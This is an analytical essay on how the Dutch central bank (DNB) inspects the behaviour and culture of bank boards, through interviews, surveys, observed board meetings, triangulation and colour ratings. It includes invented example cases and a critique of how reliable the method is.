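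Raaijmakers told Starling Insights that scaling up these inspections was always DNB's biggest challenge. An annual exercise to identify and profile risks helped, but she would have liked to do more. Such profiling can help DNB decide where to look, but by her argument about off-site work it cannot replace an inspection. She also recommends machine-learning tools that search audit records, policies and other data for signs of risky behaviour. DNB's current supervisory strategy, *Visie op Toezicht 2025-2028*, lists governance and behaviour among the themes that now have a fixed place in its supervision. This could spread the work over more people, but ordinary supervisors may lack the specialists' training.

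### One decision and a working hypothesis

After DNB chooses an institution, the inspectors read about its market, business model, main problems and key people. They also look at its governance documents, staff surveys, succession plans and incentives. Then they form what DNB calls an inspection hypothesis, which in practice is often a question about how a group decides, leads or communicates.

In one case, supervisors of a large institution could not tell whether the management board or the supervisory board was "calling the shots". The inspectors mapped the relationships at the top, including how often and in what way the chief executive and the chairman of the supervisory board were in contact. The supervisory board seemed to be the main link between the management board and two large shareholders, so the inspectors decided to study how effective it was.

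Supervisors also pick one strategic decision to examine in detail, such as a merger, an acquisition or a new product. DNB prefers strategic decisions to operational ones, such as setting credit policy, because operational decisions depend more on calculation and leave less room for ambition, loyalty and fear. Inspectors can ask what the board hoped to gain from an acquisition, whose interests were considered, and whether anyone weighed the disadvantages.

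Asking about a specific decision also makes it harder for directors to answer in generalities. Most directors would probably say their board welcomes dissent. If the inspectors ask who objected to a particular acquisition and what happened next, they can compare the directors' answers with each other and with the minutes.

A single decision cannot show a pattern. A board may take unusual care over a large acquisition while approving risky loans every week with little discussion. If the acquisition has already gone badly, hindsight will also tend to make the warning signs look clearer to inspectors and directors than they were at the time.

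The hypothesis can influence the findings too. Suppose ordinary supervisors suspect a chief executive of being too dominant. Their suspicion may lead DNB to choose the institution, shape the inspectors' question and influence which decision they study. If the inspectors then find dominance, several steps of the work may seem to support that finding independently, although they all began with the same suspicion. An open question, such as who is really in charge, is safer than a hypothesis that blames a particular person. Even with an open question, inspectors who concentrate on the supervisory board will see less of what is wrong elsewhere.

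At DNB, colleagues from outside the inspection challenge the findings, but by then the team has already decided what to look for. It would help if, at the start, inspectors also wrote down what evidence would count against their hypothesis and asked an outsider to suggest a different one.

### The kick-off meeting and the problem of trust

Directors cannot refuse the inspection, yet inspectors need them to speak frankly about themselves and their colleagues. One board member described this to DNB as a "charged relationship". Initial trust depends partly on the institution's earlier dealings with DNB, so inspectors look into those while preparing. DNB has found that insiders do not usually say what is going on until they feel comfortable with the inspectors.

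Preparation ends with a kick-off meeting with the management board. Inspectors explain the assumptions and analysis behind the inspection and what they expect from the board. They also acknowledge that it is awkward to ask for candour in a compulsory inspection. DNB holds the meeting in person because it believes a letter cannot build trust or address suspicions.

This openness lets directors agree on their story beforehand, because they know which decision the inspectors will study. But they would find out anyway once the inspectors asked for the minutes, and directors who felt ambushed would probably say less.

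DNB reports that interviewees are often surprised by how much they have shared, and that institutions often accept its findings. It takes this acceptance as a sign that it has uncovered the essential issues. Acceptance is weak evidence of that, because an institution may also agree with its supervisor to end the inspection as quickly as possible.

The greatest threat to trust is the fit and proper test, which DNB can use to keep someone off a board. Many bankers told Conley and colleagues that they believed the behaviour inspections fed into the test. DNB's staff denied any direct connection, though some conceded that concerns could leak out when they shared information with other supervisors. One said that an inspection had never triggered a reassessment of a director. The bankers' fear is still understandable, because DNB wrote in its 2015 book that its supervision of behaviour had led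 to the dismissal of board members in a number of cases, and the inspection team belonged to the same division as the people who ran the tests.

The fear may also be useful. A lawyer who had advised many boards thought DNB's programme had led supervisory boards to start asking tougher questions, but that almost none of this would have happened if directors had not believed their positions were at stake. Conley and colleagues wonder whether trust would develop more easily if DNB could credibly promise to keep the inspections and the tests separate. They doubt it could fully promise this, because inspectors who discover that a director is a serious danger to a bank can hardly keep that from their colleagues.

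## Gathering evidence: documents, interviews, surveys and observed board meetings

After the kick-off meeting, inspectors investigate how the board reached the decision they chose to study and how its members behaved towards each other. They begin with documents and usually observe a board meeting late in the inspection, when they know the case and the people. They use several sources because each has weaknesses. For example, a director can give a flattering account in an interview but would struggle to alter last year's minutes.

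### Documents on the chosen decision

Inspectors ask for the papers behind the decision, such as board minutes, scenario plans and analyses of the bank's strengths and weaknesses. They also look at who sat on the board, what its members knew, how much time they had for the job and how independent they were. Inspectors use what they find to help write the interview questions.

Documents are most useful for establishing the order of events. If a bank agreed to an acquisition on 10 May and the risk department delivered its analysis on 12 May, the analysis played no part in the decision, even if the directors remember otherwise. Inspectors can also check how much of the risk and compliance staff's advice the business adopts, which DNB treats as a sign of whether those staff can act as a counterweight. A high adoption rate can be misleading, because the business will adopt nearly all the advice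 of risk managers who have learned to give only welcome advice.

DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture*, a 2013 brochure for banks and other regulators, gives examples of good and bad paperwork. A good proposal contains a risk analysis, possible solutions and clear points for the board to decide. Good minutes are business-like and state what the board weighed up. DNB criticises both sketchy minutes and literal accounts of the meeting. An inspector would probably learn more from a literal account, though DNB's advice may be sound for a bank, because a summary can list five considerations without showing that the board spent half a minute on four of them.

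Inspectors who rely on documents will also miss whatever directors settle elsewhere, because a board's minutes could look orderly even when a few members dominate its decisions. DNB describes a large, multinational supervisory board in which a small group, including the chairman, got information in advance and had a disproportionate influence on decisions. The chairman admitted that he found it hard to listen to new members' views instead of explaining to them how the board did things.

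### Self-assessments by board members

In 2013 DNB asked one or two key officials at each institution to fill in a questionnaire about leadership, decision-making, communication, group dynamics and mindset. By 2015 it was asking all board members to do so, usually before their interviews. Some questions concern the members' own reflectiveness and social skills. When the same issue comes up in every member's answers, inspectors add it to the interview topics. The questionnaire also gives directors a sense of what kind of inspection to expect.

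Some directors have answered by referring DNB to their curriculum vitae, or have written that they do not understand the questions. DNB generally insists on a proper answer. It thinks many directors rose through technical ability and are not used to examining themselves. This is plausible, but a director may also fear that a frank answer about poor social skills will count against them in a fit and proper test. Inspectors should therefore be slow to conclude that a director who sends a curriculum vitae is incapable of self-reflection.

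Directors who do answer may be sincerely wrong. DNB draws on Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how people learn in organisations and found that most people behave very differently from how they think they do, without realising it. A chief executive who silences colleagues may honestly describe himself as open to criticism. Differences between the forms are therefore likely to be more useful than any single form. If the chief executive reports lively debate and four colleagues report none, the inspectors can ask why. Agreement is harder to interpret, since directors can compare their answers before sending them in.

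### Interviews

DNB considers the interview the core of its method. At banks and insurers, inspectors interview members of both boards, staff and sometimes senior people in the control functions. They work from prepared questions but can follow up anything unexpected. They keep a verbatim record so the team can go back to a director's own words instead of relying on the interviewer's impression.

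Interviewees have to answer without help from others, although they can rehearse beforehand. DNB also thinks that interviewers can judge the validity of an answer partly from non-verbal signs. That seems optimistic, because a director who hesitates and looks away may be hiding something, or may simply dislike discussing a colleague with an official who could affect both their careers.

The interviewer approaches the decision from three perspectives. One is actual behaviour, meaning what the interviewee did and how they saw the rest of the board behave. DNB distinguishes a person's formal role in the decision from the informal role they played. Suppose a bank has bought a smaller lender, and the finance chief's formal role was to check the price. The interviewer asks when she first heard about the deal and learns that the chief executive had already promised the seller an answer by Friday.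 Her informal role was to find figures that justified the price. The interviewer then asks who else knew this and whether anyone suggested waiting.

Supervisors also look at what drives the behaviour, which in DNB's iceberg model means group dynamics and mindset. Few directors could give a useful answer if asked to describe their group dynamics, so interviewers ask for examples. DNB compares this to the critical-incident technique, which John Flanagan published in 1954. In that technique, the interviewer asks people to describe an event they experienced that helped or hindered the activity under study.

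An interviewer who wants to find out whether a board tolerates dissent could ask about the last time someone changed the board's mind. A director who remembers an occasion can say who spoke, how the chief executive reacted and what happened to the proposal. If no director can think of one, that is also informative. The main drawback of such questions is that people remember dramatic events and may never mention a routine habit, such as approving every loan proposal in five minutes, though it could matter more.

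Interviewers also pay attention to jargon, repeated expressions and emotion, because these can point to values that the speaker takes for granted. During one inspection of a board's effectiveness, members kept using the word "respect", so the inspectors asked each of them what it meant and why they used it so often. They interpreted the answers using Bruce Tuckman's model of how teams develop, in which members of a new team avoid controversy because they want to be accepted. Once they trust each other a little, they begin to disagree openly. Later they settle on shared goals and norms, and some teams eventually work together smoothly.

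DNB concluded that the members of this board were still getting to know each other and were close to the stage of open confrontation. "Respect" meant the politeness of a new team, which DNB assessed as a risk because it hindered plain criticism.

It was sensible to ask about the word "respect" instead of guessing what it meant, but the conclusion depends heavily on the model. Members of a long-standing board that had once quarrelled badly might talk about respect just as often because they feared another quarrel. Inspectors would need to know how long the members had worked together and what they had been through. DNB says it takes both into account.

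The third perspective is how interviewees make sense of events, including which behaviour they find meaningful and why, and which they think unimportant. Two directors may agree that the chief executive interrupted the chief risk officer, but one may see ordinary impatience and the other a warning to everyone present. Interviewers also look for contradictions between what people say and what they do, hoping to get past answers that merely sound good. One question in the DNB brochure is whether the board has ever passed up an opportunity because it did not fit the strategy, and a board that calls itself cautious should be able to give an example.

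Interviews are especially useful for uncovering disagreement that people keep out of meetings, where an observer would see only agreement. DNB calls it "covert opposition" when people go along with a proposal in public but object to it in private. When senior executives complain to inspectors about a board member's plans, DNB usually asks whether they have told the board member. Some reply that they could not possibly do so because the board member never listens.

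An interview may show how people feel but not who is right. DNB's *Leading by example*, a 2013 report on about 30 inspections, describes a management board that accused its supervisory board of wanting to "grill" it. The supervisory board called the management board's answers "defensive". Inspectors could safely conclude that the two boards distrusted each other. To judge whether the questions were unfair or the answers evasive, they would need to know what was said.

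### Employee surveys and informal observation

Inspectors cannot interview thousands of employees, so they survey employees at all levels. The version in DNB's 2013 brochure had 30 statements about leadership, decision-making, communication, group dynamics and mindset. A typical statement in the DNB book is that leaders and managers behave according to the organisation's core values. The survey also includes open questions.

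Inspectors can use a survey to check whether the board's view of the bank matches what staff further down experience. If directors describe an open culture but most branch staff say nobody listens to them, the board is probably missing something. Surveys are less useful for explaining the mismatch. Positive answers can also be misleading, because an employee may agree that managers live up to the core values only because those values are too vague to violate.

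Survey averages can hide problems in the part of the bank that matters most. Suppose that only 20% of the 50 people on a trading desk say they can safely report a problem, compared with 80% of the bank's other 950 employees. The bank-wide figure is 77%, close to the 80% elsewhere. Inspectors therefore need results for each unit, but employees in a small unit may worry that managers will work out who gave which answers.

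According to Conley and colleagues, an early pilot of the Dutch programme included a metric, which DNB later abandoned. DNB's staff had concluded that assessing culture is a matter of judgement. Some bankers disagreed, and one said that the frequent, consistent surveys at their own bank could predict problems. DNB was probably right not to reduce a board to a score, but repeating the same questions would make it easier to see whether anything had changed.

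Inspectors also learn by spending time in the building. The 2013 brochure lists observations made while walking around, eating in the staff canteen or chatting by the drinks dispenser as a separate method. DNB used these observations to illustrate and corroborate its findings. At one bank, DNB found that compliance staff and the business they checked worked in different parts of the building. Only the employees could explain what this distance meant to them. The compliance staff resented always having to make contact, while the business staff thought it natural to stay at their desks, since they were the ones making money.

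### Observing a board meeting

Apart from the canteen visits, the methods described so far give inspectors other people's accounts of behaviour. At board meetings, inspectors can observe behaviour directly. Two inspectors attend a meeting and concentrate on how the members discuss the agenda, paying little attention to the content. DNB does not assess whether the board has chosen the right strategy.

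Inspectors who observe a board meeting late in the assessment know from the interviews which relationships to watch, and the directors have already met them, which may make their presence less distracting. But by then the inspectors have also formed an opinion. DNB says that, in its experience, an observation solidifies the picture it already has from the other instruments. Observers may see what they expect, so it would help to send one who knows the interview findings and one who does not, and to have them write up the meeting separately.

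DNB's chapters on communication and group dynamics describe much that observers can record. The middle column of the table below follows DNB fairly closely, and the last column gives other explanations that an observer would have to rule out.

| What observers record | What it may indicate | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks, how often and for how long | Who has power, formally or informally | The item belongs to that person's portfolio |
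| Whom the chair gives the floor or asks for input | Differences in status | The chair already has the others' written advice |
| Who responds to whom | Coalitions and subgroups | Two members are jointly responsible for the item |
| What happens after someone dissents | Whether the board can use disagreement | A committee has already dealt with the point |
| Posture, facial expressions and listening | Tension, fear or boredom | Tiredness, or unease about the visitors |

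DNB recommends tracking how often board members interact as the easiest way to find a pattern. It notes that a member with several portfolios will naturally take part in much of the conversation. A raw count of speaking time can therefore make a hard-working director look domineering.

Observers also distinguish the content of a remark from what it conveys about the speaker's relationship to the listener. At one meeting, a member asked a question to clarify the minutes and a colleague replied that he "should read more carefully", which was a comment on him rather than on the minutes. If this happens often, members will probably stop asking simple questions. DNB saw something similar on some boards with a specialist finance and risk committee, where committee members responded irritably to questions and the non-experts became reluctant to ask about basic points. On other such boards, committee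 members took time to explain the issues to the rest of the board.

DNB also looks at the roles board members take. It wants some to propose, some to support, some to challenge and some to stand back and offer perspective, and thinks good boards move easily between these roles. When members only propose and support, DNB calls it "courteous compliance". This is most common in new teams and is especially noticeable under time pressure, when dissent seems inappropriate. Small routines can have a similar effect. The DNB brochure criticises boards whose members always sit in the same seats and speak in the same order, since the last person may have little left to add.

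The board's reaction to dissent is probably the most valuable thing to record. Observers can note whether anyone takes up an objection, whether the chair asks for more detail, and whether the proposal changes. They also distinguish disagreement about the task, such as how to interpret a forecast, from personal conflict. DNB considers personal conflict harmful but open disagreement about the task useful, so a heated argument about loan losses may be a better sign than a meeting with no disagreement.

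However, observers who watch only the process can misjudge the discussion. A board may share speaking time evenly and ask many open questions without anyone raising the most important one. Or a risk officer may expose a decisive flaw in a proposal with one short technical remark that a psychologist does not recognise as a challenge. It would make sense for one of the two observers to understand banking well enough to notice when this happens, even if neither is there to judge the decision itself.

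### A sample observation sheet

The sheet below is invented. A management board of six spends 40 minutes discussing whether to buy a portfolio of mortgages from another bank. The finance chief wrote the proposal.

| Member | Speaking time | Turns | Times the chair gave them the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (chair) | 16 minutes | 20 | Not applicable |
| Finance chief | 12 minutes | 11 | 5 |
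| Head of lending | 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| Chief risk officer | 4 minutes | 4 | 0 |
| Operations chief | 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| Head of retail banking | 0 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The observers also write down four events:

- In minute 2, the chief executive says that he favours the purchase and asks the finance chief to present it.
- In minute 23, the chief risk officer points out that the estimate of losses assumes that house prices will not fall. The chief executive replies that they have been through this and asks the finance chief about funding. Nobody returns to the point.
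- From minute 25 to minute 30, the head of retail banking looks at his phone.
- In minute 40, the board approves the proposal without changes.

The observers can say with confidence that two people did 70% of the talking, that the chair never invited the chief risk officer to speak, and that the only objection they recorded received no substantive answer. The chief executive also gave his opinion before the discussion, which DNB lists as one way a chair dominates a board. Two competent observers would probably agree on all of this, and the board would find it hard to dispute.

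They cannot yet say that the chief executive dominates the board. The finance chief had written the paper, so she had good reason to speak for 12 minutes. An equal share would have been 6 minutes and 40 seconds each, but six people with different jobs have no reason to speak equally about mortgages. The chief executive may also have been right that they had already discussed the point about house prices, perhaps for two hours at a committee meeting the week before. The head of retail banking may have been silent because he agreed, was afraid or was bored.

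Inspectors can check most of these possibilities. They could time how long each person speaks on a second item that another director had prepared. If the finance chief dropped to 3 minutes while the chief executive still spoke for 16, she probably spoke longer on the first item because it was in her portfolio, and he probably speaks that long out of habit. Inspectors could also read the committee's minutes to see if anyone had discussed house prices, and ask the head of retail banking what he thought of the purchase and whether he had told anyone.

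Speaking times can also make a bad discussion look good. Suppose the chief executive had let each of the other five speak for 7 minutes and then used the last 5 minutes to announce a conclusion that ignored everything they had said. He would have spoken less than anyone else. DNB found this behaviour on real boards and calls it "pseudo-facilitation". An observer would detect it only by comparing the conclusion with what the others had said.

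### Whether boards perform for observers

Directors know the two visitors are supervisors, so they have a reason to behave better than usual. DNB acknowledges that board observations are controversial but says the meetings proceed fairly naturally. It quotes Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the Dutch insurer Aegon, who told the magazine *Vrij Nederland* in 2013 that he had wondered if the observation would work, but that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". He also said he was pleased to hear how outsiders experienced the atmosphere at his company.

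Several people interviewed by Conley and colleagues had a similar impression. One banker said that board members had agreed to be on their best behaviour but stopped noticing the observers after five minutes. Another told the observers after a three-hour meeting that he could have been playing the part of a well-behaved chief executive. They replied that a real "macho CEO" could keep that up for only half an hour.

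Others thought the observers had changed the meeting. One chief executive asked his own board during an observed meeting why they were "acting weird", and considered the exercise a bizarre experiment. His board settled its disagreements beforehand because he feared the inspectors would misinterpret them. A consultant said some clients postponed sensitive topics until the observers had gone, and doubted that observation was as effective as DNB believed.

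These remarks are anecdotes from people with something at stake. Wynaendts was speaking publicly about his company's supervisor, and a critic of the programme has a reason to make it sound absurd. If Argyris and Schön are right that people are poor judges of their own behaviour, a director's feeling that a meeting was normal does not show that it was. DNB supports its view with its own experience rather than a comparison of observed and unobserved meetings, so nobody can say how much observation changes a meeting.

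Both sides may be partly right, because some things are easier to hide from an observer than others. A chief executive who habitually interrupts people will probably do so at some point in a three-hour meeting. But a board can take an awkward item off the agenda in advance, so nobody has to pretend during the meeting. Observers are therefore more likely to see how board members usually treat each other than what they disagree about.

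Staging a board meeting can make the board look worse. Conley and colleagues found it odd that the chief executive feared showing disagreement, since inspectors regard robust debate as healthy. If his board had argued everything out the day before, the inspectors would have watched it approve one item after another with hardly any discussion, which DNB describes as a warning sign. They could then have concluded that nobody challenges the chief executive.

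Inspectors can do several things to limit the problem:

- They can compare the agenda with the board's annual plan and ask the company secretary which items the board has moved.
- They can record speaking times separately for each half-hour. If the chief executive is quiet at first and takes over later, the later figures are probably closer to normal.
- They can ask people who regularly attend but do not sit on the board, such as the secretary or a risk manager, whether the meeting was typical.
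- They can attend more meetings and check what they see against interviews with people lower in the hierarchy, as Conley and colleagues suggest.

Even if board members behaved as they normally do, a single meeting would be a small sample. If a board meets 12 times a year and has a serious argument at three of those meetings, an inspector who attends one at random has a 75% chance of seeing no serious argument, and one who attends two has a 55% chance. DNB accepts that one meeting is not enough for major conclusions and uses the visit as additional information. It also describes its inspection results as a snapshot and doubts that supervisors will hear and see everything relevant.

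The ECB also attends board and committee meetings as part of its supervision of governance. Its supervisors sit silently and, according to Elderson, look at which subjects cause tension, which ones the board neglects and which members most influence decisions. Observers need to know what the board should be discussing to notice a neglected subject, so the ECB seems to pay more attention to content than DNB does. In 2023 Elderson was still asking whether the ECB should use organisational psychologists' insights in its behavioural assessments.

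Some critics objected that supervisors were trying to take over the running of banks from their management. Elderson replied that attendance at board meetings is "targeted and limited", and that the ECB has never sought to take part regularly or to influence a board's decisions. This answers the complaint about the ECB's intentions, but the mere presence of supervisors may still affect what a board is willing to discuss.

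Elderson also reported that the ECB's observers often see no sign of constructive challenge. One reason he gave is that a dominant chief executive or chair discourages others from speaking, for instance by assuming that everyone agrees and moving on to the next item. This may well be true of many boards, but observers would also see no challenge if a board had settled its differences the day before. The ECB would need interviews or earlier drafts of the proposals to distinguish the two cases.

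## Reaching a judgement and pressing the board to change

After the interviews and the board observation, inspectors have to decide which of their quotations, survey results and notes form a pattern, how dangerous the pattern is and how hard to press the board about it. DNB reaches its judgement in five steps and expresses the result as one of three colours.

### The five steps

Each interviewer first works alone. They sort their findings under decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics, look for recurring behaviour that they found through more than one method, and mark it as a strength or a risk. Starting alone is sensible because the first confident speaker in a team meeting can easily sway the others.

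In the second step, the team combines these individual accounts and agrees on how the board behaves, what risks and benefits follow, and what might explain the behaviour. It also applies triangulation, which means that inspectors accept a conclusion only if several instruments produce consistent findings. DNB took the idea from social research. It says that its inspections are not scientific but that their reliability matters greatly.

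In the third step, supervisors who took no part in the inspection challenge the findings. Some come from DNB's ordinary supervision and others from the AFM. The team has to explain its facts and assumptions to them, and they question both. DNB spends a lot of time on these sessions because it thinks that supervisors are biased too, and that their profession, age and upbringing affect how they interpret behaviour.

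In the fourth step, the team settles on a final assessment and a colour. In the fifth, outsiders challenge that assessment again.

Triangulation is the most important safeguard here, but its value depends on whether the instruments' errors are independent. Suppose that each of three instruments has a 20% chance of wrongly pointing to a dominant chief executive. All three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but this could be as high as 20% if the errors all come from one suspicion that the inspectors had at the start.

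A team that applied triangulation strictly would leave out of its conclusions anything that only one person reported. This may include some of the most serious facts about a board, such as a chief executive's private threat to a risk officer. A lone allegation should therefore at least lead to further questions.

The challenge sessions have a different weakness. The challengers mainly see evidence that the team has selected, so although they can spot a poor inference, they would struggle to notice that an awkward quotation has been left out. DNB does not report how often a challenge has overturned a finding.

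### Red, orange and green

The colour determines how DNB will treat the institution.

| | Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| When behaviour has to change | Soon | Over the medium term | No intervention needed in the medium term |
| DNB's strategy | Formal action to secure quick changes | Explaining its norms and expectations | Appraisal and confirmation |
| Inspectors' attitude | Healthy suspicion | Educating and directing | Trust |
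| Inspectors' behaviour | Set limits, confront the board and raise the pressure, with force if necessary | Recognise strengths, confront the board about risks and discuss improvements | Discuss strengths and agree how to maintain them |

DNB rates an institution red when its board cannot question its own beliefs and does not recognise risky behaviour. But DNB also says that the risks at an orange institution have usually not yet caused major financial problems, because otherwise it would be red. So an institution can apparently be rated red either for major financial problems or for how its board responds to criticism.

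There is a practical reason to combine the two, since dialogue will achieve little with a board that sees nothing to discuss and may be too slow for a bank already in trouble. However, this makes the colour a poor measure of danger, because a board that denies a fairly harmless habit could get the same colour as one whose habits have already caused the bank large losses.

### An invented case

The invented management board whose 40-minute discussion of mortgages appeared on the observation sheet can serve again here. Suppose that the inspectors chose to study the bank's purchase of a consumer lender a year earlier, which the chief executive had proposed. They have collected the following:

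- **Documents:** The board received 60 proposals in the past year and approved 57 without changes. The minutes record no objection to buying the lender.
- **Self-assessments:** The chief executive writes that the board debates vigorously. Two of the other five members agree, and three say that debate is limited.
- **Interviews:** Four of the five knew that the chief executive wanted the lender before they saw any figures. The chief risk officer doubted the loss estimates but told only the finance chief. She adds that her predecessor left after a row with the chief executive. Two risk managers say that they soften their reports.
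- **Survey:** 74% of all staff agree that managers welcome bad news, but only 41% of the risk department do.
- **Observed meeting:** The chief executive gave his opinion first, and the one recorded objection got no real answer.

One interviewer, working alone, files the missing objection under decision-making, the chief executive's early announcement under leadership, and the doubts shared in private under group dynamics. The interviewer also notes strengths, such as clear papers and quick decisions. The team then meets and considers three possible findings.

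| Possible finding | Evidence | Team's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Directors rarely challenge the chief executive | Minutes, self-assessments, interviews and observed meeting | Accept |
| Risk staff hesitate to report bad news | Survey and interviews | Accept |
| The chief executive punishes dissent | One remark in one interview | Do not accept, but try to speak to the predecessor |

At the challenge session, a supervisor from the AFM asks whether the 57 unchanged proposals show a lack of challenge, or whether staff had already improved them before they reached the board. The team checks the earlier drafts of ten proposals from department heads and three from the chief executive. The risk department's comments had led to substantial changes in eight of the department heads' proposals but none of the chief executive's.

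The team therefore concludes more narrowly that the bank tests ordinary proposals well, though below board level, but that nobody tests the chief executive's. This finding is fairer to the bank but more worrying, because his proposals include the acquisitions.

The team chooses orange because the lender has not made large losses and most directors admit they should have asked more about it. At the final challenge, a colleague argues for red because the chief executive is already talking about another purchase. The team stays with orange but decides to tell the board that it expects a change before the next acquisition.

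### Whether two teams would agree

Another competent team might count the self-assessments and interviews as one source, because the same directors produced both. The finding about the chief executive would still hold, since the minutes and the observed meeting also support it. The finding about risk staff is weaker, because the survey result and the interviews both come from one department, which may simply have a grievance. DNB does not say how many instruments count as "several".

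The teams could also disagree about the colour. Suppose the chief executive says, "I do speak first, and in nine years it has never caused us a problem." One team may think he recognises his behaviour and can discuss it, which suggests orange. Another may think he recognises it but denies the risk, which suggests red. The bank would face either a conversation or formal action, depending on which team assessed it. A third team might even consider green, reasoning that the bank has prospered and its ordinary checks work.

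DNB does not seem to have published figures on how often its assessors agree. The numerical metric it tried in an early pilot and dropped would have made agreement easier to measure. Conley and colleagues thought explicit cultural standards might amount to regulation by stealth and go beyond DNB's legal mandate. That is a reasonable objection to scoring banks against a fixed model, but DNB could still compare the colours two teams give the same bank.

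Such a comparison would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two teams assess the same 100 institutions, and each rates 10 red, 60 orange and 30 green. If they assigned the colours at random in these proportions, they would still agree about 46 times (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.46). If they agreed 70 times, that would be 24 of the 54 agreements possible beyond chance, or 44%. Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. So even with 70% agreement, an institution's rating could depend a lot on which team assessed it.

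The closest evidence comes from health care, where the research is also thin. *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, a study of hospital inspections in England, describes earlier work in which two teams assessed a large Australian teaching hospital at the same time and agreed closely. Researchers also found high reliability in nursing home inspections in Australia, but low reliability in those in the United States. A few broad standards may produce more agreement than many detailed ones, which slightly favours DNB's approach over a long checklist.

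Tuijn (2014) compared health-care inspectors' judgements with their organisation's own standard. The correlation was highest after the inspectors had held a consensus meeting, but was still only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using more inspectors helped, but adjusting the inspection instrument did not. These results give some support to DNB's use of teams and group discussion, but also suggest that a good deal of error can remain despite these precautions. A hospital visit and a study of a board are different enough that I would not apply the 0.48 figure to DNB's assessments.

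### The challenging dialogue

DNB sees the diagnosis as a way to change behaviour. It presents its findings to the board in what it calls a challenging dialogue. Inspectors describe the board's strengths and risks, say what behaviour they expect, require the board to act and say they will monitor the results. They rely less on letters and reports because they want the directors to recognise the problem and take responsibility for it.

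Part of the reasoning comes from John Kotter, a writer on organisational change, who considers it more effective to show people a problem in a way that makes them feel it than to give them analysis to think about. In the invented case, inspectors could tell the board that its challenge process is inadequate, or they could go back over the observed meeting with the directors, starting at minute 23, and ask why nobody returned to the risk officer's point about house prices. The directors would find the second approach harder to dismiss, and probably more painful.

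DNB also wants boards to question the beliefs behind their behaviour. It draws on Argyris's distinction between single-loop learning, in which people change what they do but keep their assumptions, and double-loop learning, in which they question those assumptions. A board with disappointing results might invest in different portfolios (single-loop) or ask whether its business model still makes sense (double-loop). If the invented board gave the risk officer a slot on every agenda but still believed that objecting to the chief executive wastes time, DNB would want it to examine that belief.

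DNB expects a board to use several methods of change at once. It considers incentives alone less effective because people also learn by copying others and by reasoning, and much of their behaviour is automatic. For the invented board, this could mean that the chief executive speaks last, the chair of the supervisory board openly thanks directors who object, and the board reviews one past decision every quarter.

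In its 2023 review, DNB admits that open discussion with institutions sometimes conflicts with the need to give a clear message, and can make them less willing to acknowledge and deal with a risk. Directors may leave a friendly conversation believing that the matter is optional. DNB also says that its detailed questions and the measures it requires may reinforce the habit of rushing to fix symptoms. A bank that has to report on 40 action points every month will have little time to think about why problems recur.

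### When a board denies the problem

If a board does not reflect on its behaviour or recognise the risk, DNB moves to what it calls "intrusive supervision". At this stage, it says, learning "basically has no priority". DNB tells the board what has to change in the short term and increases the pressure until the change is made. Inspectors told Conley and colleagues that they usually rely on strong persuasion, and that a bank eventually realises they are serious because they keep coming back.

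Supervisors back their persuasion with the threat of formal measures. According to its *Supervisory Strategy 2025-2028*, DNB can issue an instruction to make an institution comply with the law, or impose a fine as punishment. The choice depends partly on how serious and culpable the breach is, and partly on the institution's attitude to compliance. Inspectors can't fine a board for being defensive, because these measures require a breach of some legal standard.

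Raaijmakers, who wrote the book's chapter on method, told Starling Insights that people have to "feel the pain in order to really change". She doubts that most of the industry has felt enough of it. Her view is harsher than that of DNB, which prefers to rely on people's own motivation, but the two are compatible if pressure gets a board to start listening.

DNB risks treating disagreement as denial. It says that whether a defensive reaction is justified is irrelevant to its task of reducing the risk. That attitude may be useful when a board is merely offended, but sometimes a board is defensive because the inspectors are wrong, and DNB would then respond to its objection with more pressure. Before rating a board red for lack of recognition, DNB could ask people outside the inspection to consider the board's best counterargument. It could use its existing challenge sessions for this if the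 board were able to present its case there.

Initial anger does not reliably predict whether an institution will change. Conley and colleagues heard of one board member who was furious about DNB's report, but two years later the institution had successfully made the proposed changes. Another institution resisted, and when inspectors returned they found little change and lasting resentment.

### Follow-up and departures

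DNB expects old habits to return, particularly under stress, so it follows some institutions for years. Its 2023 review describes two of them, which it calls Bank A and Bank B. At first, both focused strongly on results, blamed outside causes for their problems and started new changes before finishing old ones. DNB advised their leaders to set a better example, encourage feedback from staff and look for causes before choosing solutions.

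Bank A later held sessions at which its boards reflected on their own part in problems, and it tried to make teams feel safer. But a heavy workload and an emphasis on targets still led people to act before they understood a problem. They also felt misunderstood, especially by the supervisor. Bank B became more aware of its habit of rushing to solutions and gave more attention to coaching and diversity. But its managers still said little about how people worked together and planned changes in behaviour as if installing a new computer system.

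These accounts of partial progress are believable, and DNB deserves credit for reporting what did not improve. But they can't show how much of the progress was due to DNB, because both banks also changed their structure, strategy and leadership during these years.

Some board members have lost their positions because of this supervision, though DNB does not say how many. The departures may be quieter than outright dismissals. Conley and colleagues heard about a dysfunctional chief executive whom DNB persuaded to leave. He later thanked DNB because he had known he was wrong for the job but had not found a graceful way out.

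An executive's departure may not solve the problem, however. In 2023, DNB criticised supervisory boards that deal with a conflict among executives by replacing one or two of them. The remaining executives feel cleared of blame, the newcomers face unrealistic expectations, and the problems usually return. Supervisors who press for a dismissal could make the same mistake.

Outsiders can rarely tell what part a supervisor played. In 2018 Olga Zoutendijk, who chaired the supervisory board of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, announced she would not seek a second term. DutchNews' *Top ABN Amro official leaves bank supervisory board under pressure* (2018) cited a newspaper report that DNB had been investigating her performance after complaints from several officials involved with the bank. The Dutch finance minister confirmed that DNB and the ECB were investigating, according to Gulf Times' *ABN Amro probed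 by ECB over chairman’s exit amid clash reports*. ABN AMRO said she could look back on a successful period.

None of these accounts describes the investigation as a behaviour-and-culture inspection. The Dutch state, the bank's largest shareholder, was also unhappy about the search for a new chief executive, so supervisory pressure was at most one of several possible reasons for her decision.

### What the inspections have found

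In 2015 DNB summed up the results of just over 50 inspections (52 according to the text of its book, 54 if the table beside it is added up). More than half of the boards it had assessed showed serious problems with their culture. Typical problems were a dominant chief executive with docile colleagues, poor adherence to the institution's own objectives, and informal decision-making that made the formal organisation irrelevant. DNB does not define "serious" or give the exact number of boards.

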